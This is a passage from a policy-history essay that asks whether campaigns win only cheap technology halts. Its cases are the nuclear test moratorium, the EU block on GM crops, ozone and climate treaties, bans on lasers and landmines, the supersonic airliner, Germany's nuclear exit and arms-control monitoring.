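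Kennedy asked the members whether they would still resume underground testing if the Soviet Union was not cheating but would respond by testing in the atmosphere. John Foster of Livermore said yes. Panofsky and Bradbury said no, and Bradbury explained that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if it alone tested in the atmosphere. Almost three years into the halt, he still thought American restraint protected the country's relative position.

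Meanwhile, testing had become politically easier. Ogle cites a July 1961 Gallup poll in which Americans favoured, by more than two to one, resuming tests even if no other country did. The Joint Chiefs and members of Congress were also pressing for tests to resume. In early August Kennedy ordered preparations for underground tests, but he did not want to test until the world could see that he had done everything possible to get a treaty. His adviser Arthur Schlesinger thought everyone at a meeting that month expected underground tests to resume eventually if the Soviet Union kept rejecting a treaty. The American halt was fragile by then, and the loss of public support for it was probably as important as any technical drawback.

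The growing disadvantages of not testing may have had a more direct effect in Moscow. At the end of July, Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that he was under strong pressure to test, especially from his scientists, who wanted to try out a 100-megaton bomb, and that the Berlin crisis had increased the pressure. Khrushchev had reason to blame American threats for a decision he may already have made. But a test series as large as the one that followed must have taken months to prepare, and American intelligence also concluded that Soviet military and technical needs had been growing. The halt probably ended in part because the Soviet Union was no longer willing to accept the disadvantages of not testing, while Kennedy still accepted them for the United States.

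## What Europe gave up by blocking new genetically modified crops

In 1958, American officials wrote down what they expected to lose by halting nuclear tests. For the European block on new genetically modified (GM) crops, the evidence is mostly economic figures on who was testing, selling and growing these crops around 1998, and who would have profited if approvals had continued. These figures can show what ministers stood to lose, but not what they expected to lose when they declared the block in June 1999.

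Europe's seed biotechnology industry was small in terms of the crops it sold, but much less so in terms of its research. The usual explanation for the block, that Europe had little to lose because the industry was small, therefore applies better to sales than to research.

### Few crops in the fields, many in trials

Europe grew almost no GM crops. In 1998 the EU had about 24,000 hectares of GM maize, nearly all of it in Spain (Wesseler 2014, *Biotechnologies and agrifood strategies*). In 2002 Spain grew 25,000 of the world's 58.7 million hectares of GM crops (Lheureux and Menrad 2004, *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*), or about one hectare in 2,300. European sales of GM seed must have been a tiny part of the $2.3 billion that Harrison gives for the world market in 1999.

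European farmers first grew GM maize commercially in 1998, and approvals stopped that October. American farmers had been buying GM seed since 1996. By 2007, GM varieties covered 91 percent of American soybean land and 73 percent of maize land, but only about 1 percent of the EU's maize land (Moschini 2008, *Biotechnology and the Development of Food Markets*). Much of that gap opened during and after the halt, so the 2007 figures are poor evidence of how small the industry was beforehand.

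Field trials are a better measure, because companies must run them before they can apply to sell a crop. In Europe, anyone planning a trial had to notify the host country's government before starting it. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) shows these notifications peaked at 264 in 1997. American notifications peaked at 1,141 in 2002.

The two counts are not directly comparable, because the United States required a new notification every year, while a European one covered 2.6 years on average. At that length, 264 European notifications a year would mean roughly 690 trials under way at once, or 60 percent of the American peak. In total, the EU received 1,687 notifications between 1991 and early 2002, equivalent to about 4,400 annual ones, while the United States registered over 8,400 trials from 1987. These estimates are rough, because trials also differed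 in size and number of sites, but Europe was probably doing at least half as much field research as the United States before the halt.

Multinational companies ran about 65 percent of the European trials, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, and several of the leading companies were European. *Industry Consolidation, Public Attitude and the Future of Plant Biotechnology in Europe* (Joly and Lemarié, 1998) lists the main takeovers of the time. AgrEvo, a joint venture of the German firms Hoechst and Schering, paid $525 million for Plant Genetic Systems, a Belgian developer of GM crops. Novartis, formed by the merger of the Swiss firms Sandoz and Ciba-Geigy, bought two French seed companies. Britain had Zeneca, whose GM tomato paste was already in the shops, and France had Rhône-Poulenc. Advanta, based in the Netherlands, was the world's sixth largest seed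 company, according to *Advanta* (Bijman, 2001).

Monsanto paid $3.7 billion for the American seed company DeKalb, seven times what AgrEvo paid for Plant Genetic Systems, and also bought Britain's Plant Breeding Institute.

The United States seems to have been further ahead in patents. *The Competing Policy Paradigms of Agricultural Biotechnology* (Graff, Hochman and colleagues, 2015) mentions a relative lack of European inventions in the agricultural life sciences. But patents are a biased measure, because a series of American legal decisions had made it possible to patent genetically engineered plants (WIPO, *Plant biotechnology*, 2019), which gave companies more reason to seek patents in the United States.

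In 1998, Europe had almost no GM crop business to lose, but it had research that might have produced one. Joly and Lemarié thought losing that research would be more serious than falling behind in growing the first GM crops. Companies were starting to identify useful plant genes quickly and patent them, and each discovery made the next one easier. Joly and Lemarié warned that if Europe fell behind in this research, the expertise could concentrate in the United States and leave "an irreversible gap".

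French policymakers knew of this danger because the country's two most important seed companies, Limagrain and Coop de Pau, were lobbying them about it. But the loss would come over about ten years. Joly and Lemarié describe French decisions in early 1997 as following a rule they call "nimtoo", for "not in my term of office". A minister who thinks this way will worry a lot about angry voters and very little about a weak seed industry in 2008.

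### Did pesticide makers want the block?

Even a large industry won't make a moratorium politically difficult for ministers if it doesn't mind the moratorium. The agricultural economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that Europe's chemical companies might not have minded the one on new genetically modified crops, and they and their colleagues have since developed the argument.

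The first GM crops reduced demand for some farm chemicals. Maize that produces its own insecticide needs less spraying, and soybeans that tolerate one powerful herbicide let a farmer use that product in place of several others. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015) report in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* that around 2000, sales of farm chemicals fell by 10 percent while farmers spent more on GM seed. Many of the companies that lost sales were European, while most of the companies that made GM seed were American. European chemical companies could therefore gain from strict rules, at least until they caught up in GM seed.

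Graff and colleagues add that Europe's lack of inventors left it with few domestic advocates for patents on engineered plants. They also question whether European consumers had always been more hostile than Americans, since early surveys found similar attitudes in both places. In their account, companies and farm groups helped shape the policy, which in turn affected consumers' views. They point out that strict rules can benefit a company that already sells GM seed, because smaller rivals cannot afford the tests.

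If this is right, the block cost the affected European companies little and may even have helped them, so ministers had less lobbying to fear. But there are good reasons to doubt that these companies wanted the block.

Agrochemical companies were moving into GM crops by buying other companies. *Innovation Challenges for the European Agbiotech Industry* (2001) identifies them as the main force behind the merging of pesticides, biotechnology and seeds. AgrEvo had spent $525 million on a GM crop company, so it had little reason to welcome a ban on new GM crops in its home market.

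Many of the crops in European trials would also have helped sell chemicals. Lheureux and Menrad found that herbicide tolerance made up 42 percent of the traits in these trials, and insect resistance only 11 percent. A company can sell a herbicide-tolerant crop together with the herbicide. AgrEvo, for instance, made the herbicide glufosinate, and Franks (1999) describes an oilseed rape modified to survive it. If farmers planted that crop, AgrEvo could expect to sell more glufosinate. The argument fits makers of insecticides and older, more selective herbicides better than it fits AgrEvo.

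A further problem is that European chemical companies lost sales mostly in North and South America, where farmers planted GM crops. An EU block could protect only their pesticide sales in Europe.

Most of the lobbying also supported GM crops. In 1997 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller advised EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry's association, on overcoming opposition. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* quotes the firm's advice to avoid arguing in public about risks to health and the environment. EuropaBio also represented American companies, so its efforts are weak evidence of what European companies wanted. However, Harrison looked for an alliance between environmentalists and European businesses that wanted protection, and found none.

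Graff and Zilberman's argument could still hold in a weaker form. European companies could have wanted approvals but fought less hard for them than Monsanto did, because they had less to gain. Harrison, who looked for an alliance, would not have detected a lack of effort. The French seed companies' behaviour gives this version some support. Joly and Lemarié describe them as lobbying for a national research programme in plant genetics, which the government could provide without approving any crops.

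The weaker form is plausible, but it explains only why industry put up a modest defence, not why ministers wanted to stop approvals.

### Farmers, shoppers and feed buyers

European farmers had less use for the first GM crops than American farmers did. By Moschini's figures, soybeans and cotton took up 64 percent of the world's GM crop area in 2007. Europe's climate largely confines cotton to Greece and southern Spain, and soybeans were a minor crop in European trials. Lemarié (2001), in *How Will US-Based Companies Make It in Europe?*, describes Monsanto's and Pioneer's key innovations as oriented towards the United States.

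The crops that mattered more to Europe were maize, oilseed rape, sugar beet and potatoes, which made up 75 percent of its field trials. In maize, the main target was the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae feed on the plant. The halt blocked new approvals but did not cancel old ones, so Spanish farmers could keep planting the insect-resistant maize they already grew. They planted 22,000 hectares of it in 1998 and 58,000 in 2004.

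*Plant Biotechnology potential impact for improving pest management in European agriculture*, a 2003 study with funding from Monsanto, Syngenta and two industry associations, looked at what other crops might offer, including herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape and wheat, insect-resistant potatoes and virus-resistant citrus fruit. But some of these would probably not have reached European farmers even without the block. Monsanto dropped GM potatoes in the United States after McDonald's declined to buy them, and it stopped developing herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 because North American growers feared losing export customers. American farmers weren't growing either crop, so European farmers can't have lost much from the block on them.

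Farmers also tend to keep only part of the gains from GM crops. Zilberman and colleagues cite US National Research Council estimates that farmers received 5 to 25 percent of the total, consumers 10 to 40 percent, and the companies that developed the seed 20 to 70 percent. The developers were mostly American, so part of the profit from any new approval in Europe would have gone abroad.

Farmers who don't adopt a successful crop can end up worse off, because the crop lowers the price of what everyone sells. In principle, this gave European farmers a reason to demand GM seed once their competitors had it, though the farm policy Seifert describes weakened that reason. According to Feedstuffs, Robert Fraley of Monsanto later complained that European farmers had not "stepped up to the plate".

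Shoppers had even less reason to object to the block. Companies had designed the first GM crops for farmers, so food made from them was no tastier or healthier, and shoppers gained only very slightly lower prices. Graff and colleagues estimate that insect-resistant crops saved each American consumer less than $2 a year, although the total came to more than half a billion dollars. If each of the EU's roughly 375 million people had saved as much, they would have saved at most $750 million a year in total. Losing that would be a real loss to the economy, but hardly anybody would have noticed it in a shopping bill, let alone voted on it. Graff and colleagues accept that Europeans were wealthy enough to go slowly, and that this may even have been rational if they valued avoiding risk highly.

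Livestock farmers depended on imported soy for feed and could have lost much more, but the EU had already authorised a herbicide-tolerant soybean for import when the halt began. Farmers could keep feeding it to their animals, and the meat needed no label. Zilberman and colleagues observe that Europe tolerated imports of GM feed while it restricted food crops. They also report that GM crops grown abroad lowered soybean prices by 20 to 40 percent, so European livestock farmers benefited from them.

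A later estimate suggests that a wider block might have cost billions of euros. In 2010 a European Commission report estimated the possible damage at €9.6 billion if feed and food supplies were disrupted because exporting countries approved GM crops faster than the EU did, according to the trade magazine Seed World. The following year the EU decided to allow traces of unapproved GM crops of up to 0.1 percent in imported feed, which it needed more than imported food, but kept a limit of zero for food.

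The soy exemption is what the strong version predicts, because governments stopped the part they could easily spare. But it may also have been a matter of procedure, since ministers could block new products just by withholding their votes, whereas cancelling an existing approval took more work. Still, EU law let a government ban an approved product on its own territory if new evidence showed a risk, and several governments later used that power against the one GM maize that European farmers were growing. Wesseler lists such bans in Hungary, Greece, France and Germany between 2005 and 2009. The EU's food safety agency rejected their scientific reasons. Governments willing to ban maize on such disputed grounds could have tried the same with soy.

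European industry also used GM microbes to make enzymes for food, and the EU was lenient about these too. In the 1980s the Dutch company Gist-Brocades began putting a cattle gene into yeast so that the yeast would produce a cheesemaking enzyme. Cheesemakers in the Netherlands, Germany and France had adopted the enzyme by 1998. When the EU tightened its labelling rules in 2003, it required labels on oil from GM soybeans but not on food made with the help of GM enzymes. The reason may have been that little or none of the enzyme remains in the food, but the exemption also spared a technology that European companies had helped to develop.

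### Which governments had the most to lose

If ministers blocked GM crops because they had little to lose, the governments that led the block should have had the smallest industries. Twelve governments signed one of the two June 1999 declarations, but Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither.

The table compares these groups by public opinion and by the number of field trials they hosted. The trial numbers come from Lheureux and Menrad. The opinions come from a 2002 survey of 16,500 people, described in a Commission press release that Times Higher Education reproduced in *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003).

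| Position in June 1999 | Governments | Most field trials, 1991–2001 | Public opinion on GM crops, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would suspend authorisations | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | France (over 500), Italy (272) | Opposed in all five |
| Wanted proof of no harm | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | Spain (180) | Opposed in Austria; in favour in Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain |
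| Joined neither declaration | Britain, Ireland, Portugal | Britain (209) | In favour in all three |

France and Italy, the two countries with the most field trials, were both in the group that led the block. Together they had received over 45 percent of all notifications in the EU. Public opinion matches the split between countries much better than the number of trials does. The public opposed GM crops in all five leading countries, and in only one of the other nine for which the press release gives a result. The survey took place three years after the declarations, so the governments' stance could have influenced the answers. But the pattern suggests that ministers were responding more to voters than to the size of the industry.

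Field trials show where companies did research, not where they had their headquarters, and a ministry may worry more about a leading domestic company than about a foreign company's test plots. The cost explanation fits better when judged by where companies were based. Of the major companies that Joly and Lemarié discuss, AgrEvo was German, Plant Genetic Systems Belgian and Zeneca British, and none of their home governments was among the first five. Germany and Belgium had joined the five by October 2001, but by then research had shrunk and Belgium had lost its leading GM crop company to foreign owners.

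France is the exception by either measure. It was home to Rhône-Poulenc and Limagrain, had more field trials than any other member state, and supplied votes that the blocking minority depended on. An approval needed 62 of the 87 weighted votes, so 26 votes could prevent one. The five governments had 30 votes with France and 20 without it. They could have found other allies, such as Austria, but would have had difficulty finding enough votes to replace France's. The moratorium also needed the Commission's cooperation, because the Commission could approve a product itself when ministers were deadlocked, as it did in 2004.

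The French government had also changed its position quickly. In February 1998 it authorised farmers to grow a GM maize from Novartis. That December the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, suspended the authorisation, and six months later the government was leading the effort to block new GM crops. Going ahead had become politically riskier over those sixteen months, although French seed companies had not become less valuable. Ministers had seen from scandals over contaminated blood and mad cow disease how a health scare could hurt them. This rise in the political risk of continuing supports the weak version.

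The French government also found a way to give up less. It was planning GénoPlante, a research programme with a budget of up to $200 million over five years, a third of it from industry. The government said publicly that the first GM crops suited American farms and that France would welcome later ones that improved food or helped the environment. Companies could therefore tolerate a block on current products while the state helped pay to develop new ones. Joly and Lemarié called this a clever strategy but were unsure it would work.

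So France can fit the strong version if the loss includes only what ministers expected to suffer while in office, after compensation. If it also includes the long-run damage that French companies were warning about, a government with a good deal to lose led the halt. It is hard to choose between these readings without a record of what French ministers expected.

### Small before the halt, or because of it

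The Commission's research centre tried to measure the damage in 2002, with the University of Hohenheim and Germany's Fraunhofer Institute. They surveyed companies and public laboratories and found that 39 percent of them, and 61 percent of the private companies, had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. Large companies had moved research, field trials and sales of new GM crops outside the EU, and small ones had stopped taking part in innovative plant biotechnology. Philippe Busquin, the European commissioner for research, warned that Europe could "become dependent on technologies developed elsewhere".

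Field trials had also collapsed. Notifications fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001, to 61. That implies about 250 in 1998, close to the record set in 1997, so research was near its peak when approvals stopped. The low figure for 2001 was a result of the halt and is not evidence that Europe had little to lose. American trials continued to rise until 2002, so the European collapse was not part of a worldwide decline.

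The official block was only one reason companies cancelled projects. About 22 percent of respondents in the survey gave legal uncertainty as their main reason. Others cited low public acceptance and doubts that anyone would buy the products. The supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients from their own brands by 1999, so companies would have had little reason to develop GM food for Europe even if ministers had kept approving it.

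The weak recovery after approvals resumed in 2004 also suggests that the block was not the only reason field research had fallen. Notifications rose only to 111 in 2007, and about 30 of those came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004. In the older member states, notifications were still less than a third of their 1997 peak. Even allowing for the longer periods they now covered, those states were doing less than half as much field research as in 1997. If the block alone had driven companies away, more of them should have returned when it ended. New rules on labelling and tracing, which ministers had demanded as a condition of ending the block, may also have discouraged them. *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST*, part of an international assessment of agricultural research, judged that a European industry making both GM crops and pesticides was unlikely to be profitable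 under the EU's revised rules.

Smaller organisations suffered most. Research institutes submitted about half of all field trial notifications in 2002 but only 15 percent in 2007, while large companies' share rose from about 35 percent in 2003 to nearly 80 percent. The Commission's review of field trials suggests that trials had become too expensive for small organisations, which also found it harder to bear the losses when protesters destroyed their crops.

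None of this gives a reliable total for what Europe lost. Seed World, a magazine for the seed trade, cites "millions" in lost investment and jobs, which is vague. It is harder still to estimate what would have happened if Europe had not blocked the crops. Some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway, and some of the companies that moved abroad sold their products there, so their shareholders lost less than the regions they left.

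The EU lost little from the trade case. The World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had unduly delayed approvals, but approvals had resumed two years earlier. WTO rulings normally require a government to change what it is doing, not to pay for past losses, and the United States did not impose retaliatory tariffs over the case. Ministers in 1999 could not have been sure that they would lose so little. Trittin's remark that they could not legally call the block a moratorium shows that they had at least thought about the legal risk.

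The EU has also been slow to act on the Commission's warnings about lost research. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the GM rules also applied to gene-edited plants, whose DNA scientists alter in precise places, often without adding genes from another species. In December 2025, more than twenty years after Busquin's warning, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt many of these plants from most of the rules, if conventional breeding could have produced the same result. The exemption would not cover plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide, the two kinds of crop that American companies brought to market in 1996 and that started the dispute.

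## Other halted technologies as tests of the claim

We can test whether low cost is necessary for a halt by checking whether any past halt was expensive when the decision-maker agreed to it. One clear example would refute the strong version of the claim.

Failing to find an expensive halt would be weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose one successful halt in five was expensive. Two halts picked at random would then both be cheap 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so even if the nuclear test moratorium and the European crop block were both cheap, they would not show that campaigns win only cheap halts. Six halts would all be cheap 26 percent of the time. Real cases are also not a random sample, because campaigners may rarely press hard for expensive halts.

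### Ozone and the climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and damage the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs by half by 1998, and they later agreed to a full phase-out. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to cut greenhouse gases by about 5 percent, but the United States never ratified it.

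Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference largely to what the United States expected to gain and lose. The Montreal estimates come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Kyoto ones are based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer:

| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
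| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit if all parties complied | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if only the United States complied | $1,373 billion | About zero |

The Montreal Protocol cost about half a percent of one year's American output, spread over decades, compared with about 5.5 percent for the Kyoto Protocol.

Both versions of the claim fit Montreal and Kyoto. Montreal was cheap and prevented enormous harm, while Kyoto was expensive and would have prevented little. Nobody offered the United States a treaty that would distinguish the two versions, one as expensive as Kyoto and as beneficial as Montreal. The benefits of such a treaty would be eleven times its cost, so the United States would join if the weak version is right and refuse if the strong version is right.

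The estimates for Montreal influenced the decision. In 1987 the EPA wanted strict controls and the White House budget office was sceptical of them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the dispute by finding that the benefits far outweighed the costs. But the EPA was counting skin cancer deaths up to 2165, mostly among people not yet born. President Reagan could expect to lose much less than $3,575 billion by continuing, and that loss probably had more to do with a Senate that had voted 80 to 2 for strong action and a public alarmed by the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

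Estimates of Kyoto's cost varied widely. An early Clinton administration analysis estimated that an average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the total cost at $2,700 per household. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, argued that the treaty's combined benefits to all countries should exceed its costs if they made the cuts cheaply. Senators were more concerned with the American share, and in 1997 they voted unanimously against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or leave out developing countries.

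The first American restrictions on CFCs were cheap partly because consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the 1974 warning. They could give up spray cans without much hardship. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays. The large American producers had lost part of their market and started looking for substitutes. By 1986 the largest, DuPont, supported an international freeze. Sunstein thinks the company was probably protecting its reputation and hoping to sell the replacements, since CFCs were not especially profitable. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the probability of the late-1970s bans by 5 to 25 percentage points, and of the stricter international rules from 1990 by 1 to 10 points.

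Britain is a harder case for the strong version. It exported CFCs, was home to one of the world's largest producers, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), and opposed strict controls for years. It still accepted the 50 percent cut, a compromise between the freeze Europeans wanted and the 95 percent cut Americans had proposed. But most European countries had not banned CFC sprays, so they could probably make much of the cut by reducing CFC use in sprays, as the United States had already done at little cost. ICI later saw that it could make money from substitutes too, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a full phase-out.

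Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. He gives much of the credit to the treaty's design. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. This threat brought countries in without members ever having to carry it out. Rich countries also paid poor ones to comply, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The threatened trade ban made it harder to continue, and the payments made restraint easier, much as American weapons data did for Britain in 1958.

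Kyoto had no comparable threat. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess emissions plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could demand a generous target for that period before agreeing to it. Many of the original targets also required little. Russia, for example, promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when they had already fallen to 70 percent of that level.

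Trade rules alone probably can't explain the difference, though. Barrett agrees that the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer were "unusually favourable", because substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements. He doubts that trade restrictions would work as well for the climate, since almost every product takes energy to make. A threat to restrict trade in almost everything would be expensive to carry out, so other countries might not believe it.

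### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser. The US Defense Department had resisted a ban, but changed its policy a few weeks before the agreement and cancelled the rifle laser soon afterwards. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the ban.

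Armies gave up little when blinding lasers were banned, because the ban was narrow. They could keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs, damage enemy sensors or dazzle people temporarily. The rules also allow permanent blindness as a side effect of a legitimate use. No army had come to rely on blinding lasers, and soldiers have many other ways to disable an enemy. The campaign was also small. The International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Swedish government did much of the campaigning, and there were no mass protests.

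The campaign against landmines was far larger. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines brought together hundreds of organisations and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. That December, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Many already had such mines, and countries in the treaty have since destroyed tens of millions of them. But the United States, Russia and China did not sign. President Clinton had wanted an exception for Korea, where American commanders counted on mines to slow a North Korean invasion.

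The contrast between blinding lasers and mines supports the strong version of the claim. In the same decade, a small campaign won over all three powers on lasers, which they could easily do without, while a huge campaign failed to win them over on mines, which they used. Other differences could explain part of the contrast, such as armies not yet having bought blinding lasers in large numbers. But a lack of pressure can't explain the refusals, because pressure was clearly greater over mines, which were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year.

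Most of the governments that did sign faced no threat of invasion, so they gave up little. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, stayed out in 1997 and joined only in 2012, when an attack seemed unlikely. In 2025 Finland gave notice that it would leave, as did Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also border Russia. All five cited the Russian threat. The strong version predicts that governments will abandon a halt when keeping it requires a large sacrifice, as these five did. The weak version can also explain their decision, because the military risk of restraint had risen and public pressure to keep the halt had not risen comparably.

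### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. The government paid most of the development costs, and Boeing won the contract for the aircraft. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted narrowly to stop the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46.

Cancelling the aircraft saved Congress money, because finishing the prototypes alone would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars more. Congress had already spent close to a billion dollars, which it could not recover. The loss fell mainly on Boeing, its suppliers and their workers in Seattle, where the company was already laying off thousands of people. Washington state's senators fought hard for the aircraft, but most members of Congress had few constituents who would lose their jobs.

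President Nixon's administration argued that cancelling Boeing's supersonic airliner would lose the country exports, jobs and its lead in aviation, and that airlines would buy the British-French Concorde instead. These losses were uncertain even then. Airlines had reserved 122 of the Boeing aircraft, but in 1969 an expert review for Nixon had advised cancelling the project, and prominent economists from both left and right opposed it. Concorde later sold only to the British and French national airlines, so Congress turned out to have given up very little.

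Campaigners had reduced the expected value of the supersonic airliner. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, and environmental groups later formed a coalition against the project. By 1970 the government was proposing to ban supersonic airline flights over land, which would largely confine the aircraft to ocean routes. Opponents also warned that exhaust from a large fleet might damage the ozone layer and cause skin cancer, three years before Rowland and Molina made their case against CFCs. The campaign probably mattered, given how close the votes were, but campaigners were asking Congress to stop funding a project that many experts already considered a bad investment.

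If Boeing had been developing the aircraft with its own money and expecting large profits, the company would have had a much harder decision, because it would have had to give up those profits for the sake of people who disliked the noise. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that campaigns can stop a project that depends on public money, but weak evidence that they can stop one that investors are eager to fund.

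### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's exit from nuclear power is the strongest candidate for an expensive halt won by protest. In 2000 Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to close each reactor after about 32 years of operation. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension within days and took the oldest reactors offline. That summer, parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022.

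In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that shutting down more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Using hourly power plant data and a machine learning model, they found that German coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

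Their estimate is €37 to €100 per resident per year, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent of Germany's output in 2011. Over ten years, it would total 1 to 3 percent of one year's output, more than the United States expected to lose under Montreal but less than under Kyoto. If the American decisions show roughly what governments consider cheap and expensive, Germany's loss falls in between. The strong version of the claim fits this case only if such a loss counts as low.

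But the claim concerns what leaders expected to lose by stopping, and in 2000 they probably expected to lose little. The timetable gave the companies years to earn back their investments, and only two reactors closed before 2011. Most of the rest would close after Schröder's government had left office. Jürgen Trittin, the minister who had described the European crop block as a de facto moratorium a year earlier, was also responsible for this policy. His party, the Greens, had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, and refusing to plan an exit could have broken up the coalition.

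Merkel had more reason to expect a serious loss. Her government had argued only months earlier that Germany needed the reactors as a bridge to renewable energy, and it was counting on about €2.3 billion a year from a new tax on nuclear fuel. The companies stood to lose tens of billions of euros in profits and were likely to sue. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

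Still, Merkel probably did not expect losses as large as those Jarvis and colleagues found. An expert commission she had appointed told her that Germany could leave nuclear power within a decade, and her plan largely restored the timetable set in 2000. The largest loss, deaths from the extra coal smoke, was also the hardest to see because nobody can tell which deaths the smoke caused. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that behavioural biases probably played a role, and stress that policymakers and the public need to know about the health effects of air pollution.

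The political risk of continuing, by contrast, was obvious. Merkel's party had governed Baden-Württemberg, a state with several reactors, since 1953, and the state was due to vote on 27 March. The day before, some 200,000 people marched against nuclear power in German cities. Her party lost the state anyway, to a coalition led by the Greens, and she went ahead with the exit.

Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Germany's nuclear exit by 10 to 30 percentage points. This may be too low if it leaves out the movement's earlier work. Leaders in France and Britain kept their reactors after Fukushima, but Germany had an anti-nuclear movement more than thirty years old, a party that had already governed on the movement's demands, and an earlier exit plan to return to. Fukushima probably explains why Merkel changed course in 2011, but the movement helps explain why Germany reacted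 so much more strongly than its neighbours.

Germany also went through with its nuclear phase-out after the cost of doing so rose sharply. In 2022 Russia cut its gas deliveries and electricity prices in Europe reached record levels. Germany had three reactors left, due to close that December. The government, which again included the Greens, kept them running for only three and a half months longer. This was partly for practical reasons, since the companies had been preparing for years to close the reactors and would have needed new fuel. But if the government had been able to give up nuclear power only when doing so was cheap, it would probably have tried harder to keep them running.

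The German exit therefore counts against the strong version, though not decisively. A defender can say that Merkel expected a moderate loss, and that 0.3 percent of output a year is affordable for a rich country. But in 2010 her government had valued the reactors enough to fight an unpopular battle for them, and six months later they could produce just as much electricity. The perceived danger of an accident had changed, and so had the number of votes she could lose over it.

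### Monitoring as a rival explanation

Cost may not be the main obstacle to halts between rival states. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most agreements fail because of inspections. A state will not stop building a weapon unless it can tell whether its rival has stopped too. But inspectors who can catch cheating may also discover other military secrets, such as where a base is vulnerable. If the inspections one side needs are too dangerous for the other, they can't make a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

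Their model has one state that could secretly arm and another that watches it. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and $\tau$ the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Arming costs $k$, and success brings a gain of $G$ compared with being caught and punished. Let $S$ be what the two states save by having a deal, and $\delta$ the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. A deal can deter cheating if

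$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented figures of $\lambda = 0.1$, $G = 100$, $k = 1$, $S = 20$ and $\delta$ close to 1, the watching state needs to detect about 39 percent of attempts in each period. A more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring, so if the gain from cheating rises to 150, the state needs to detect about 67 percent.

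There is also an upper limit on access. Beyond it, the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the monitoring required is below this limit.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that two rivals could always make a deal, however valuable the weapon was, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could have gained without a deal, because its rival would see the cheating at once and respond in the same way. Until then, both would have saved the expense of an arms race.

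The claim predicts that states will keep whatever they would lose most by giving up. The monitoring explanation predicts that states can give up even a highly valued weapon if they can monitor each other safely, and may fail to give up a useless one if they can't. Iraq illustrates the second possibility. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what inspectors learned.

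Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. This seems to contradict the strong version of the claim, because battleships were among the weapons they valued most. Coe and Vaynman explain that a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies could easily see it, while a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. British officials opposed inspections of other forces because inspections would reveal what the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". But the battleship treaties saved governments a great deal of money, and because they limited several navies at once, each gave up a lot in absolute terms but much less relative to its rivals.

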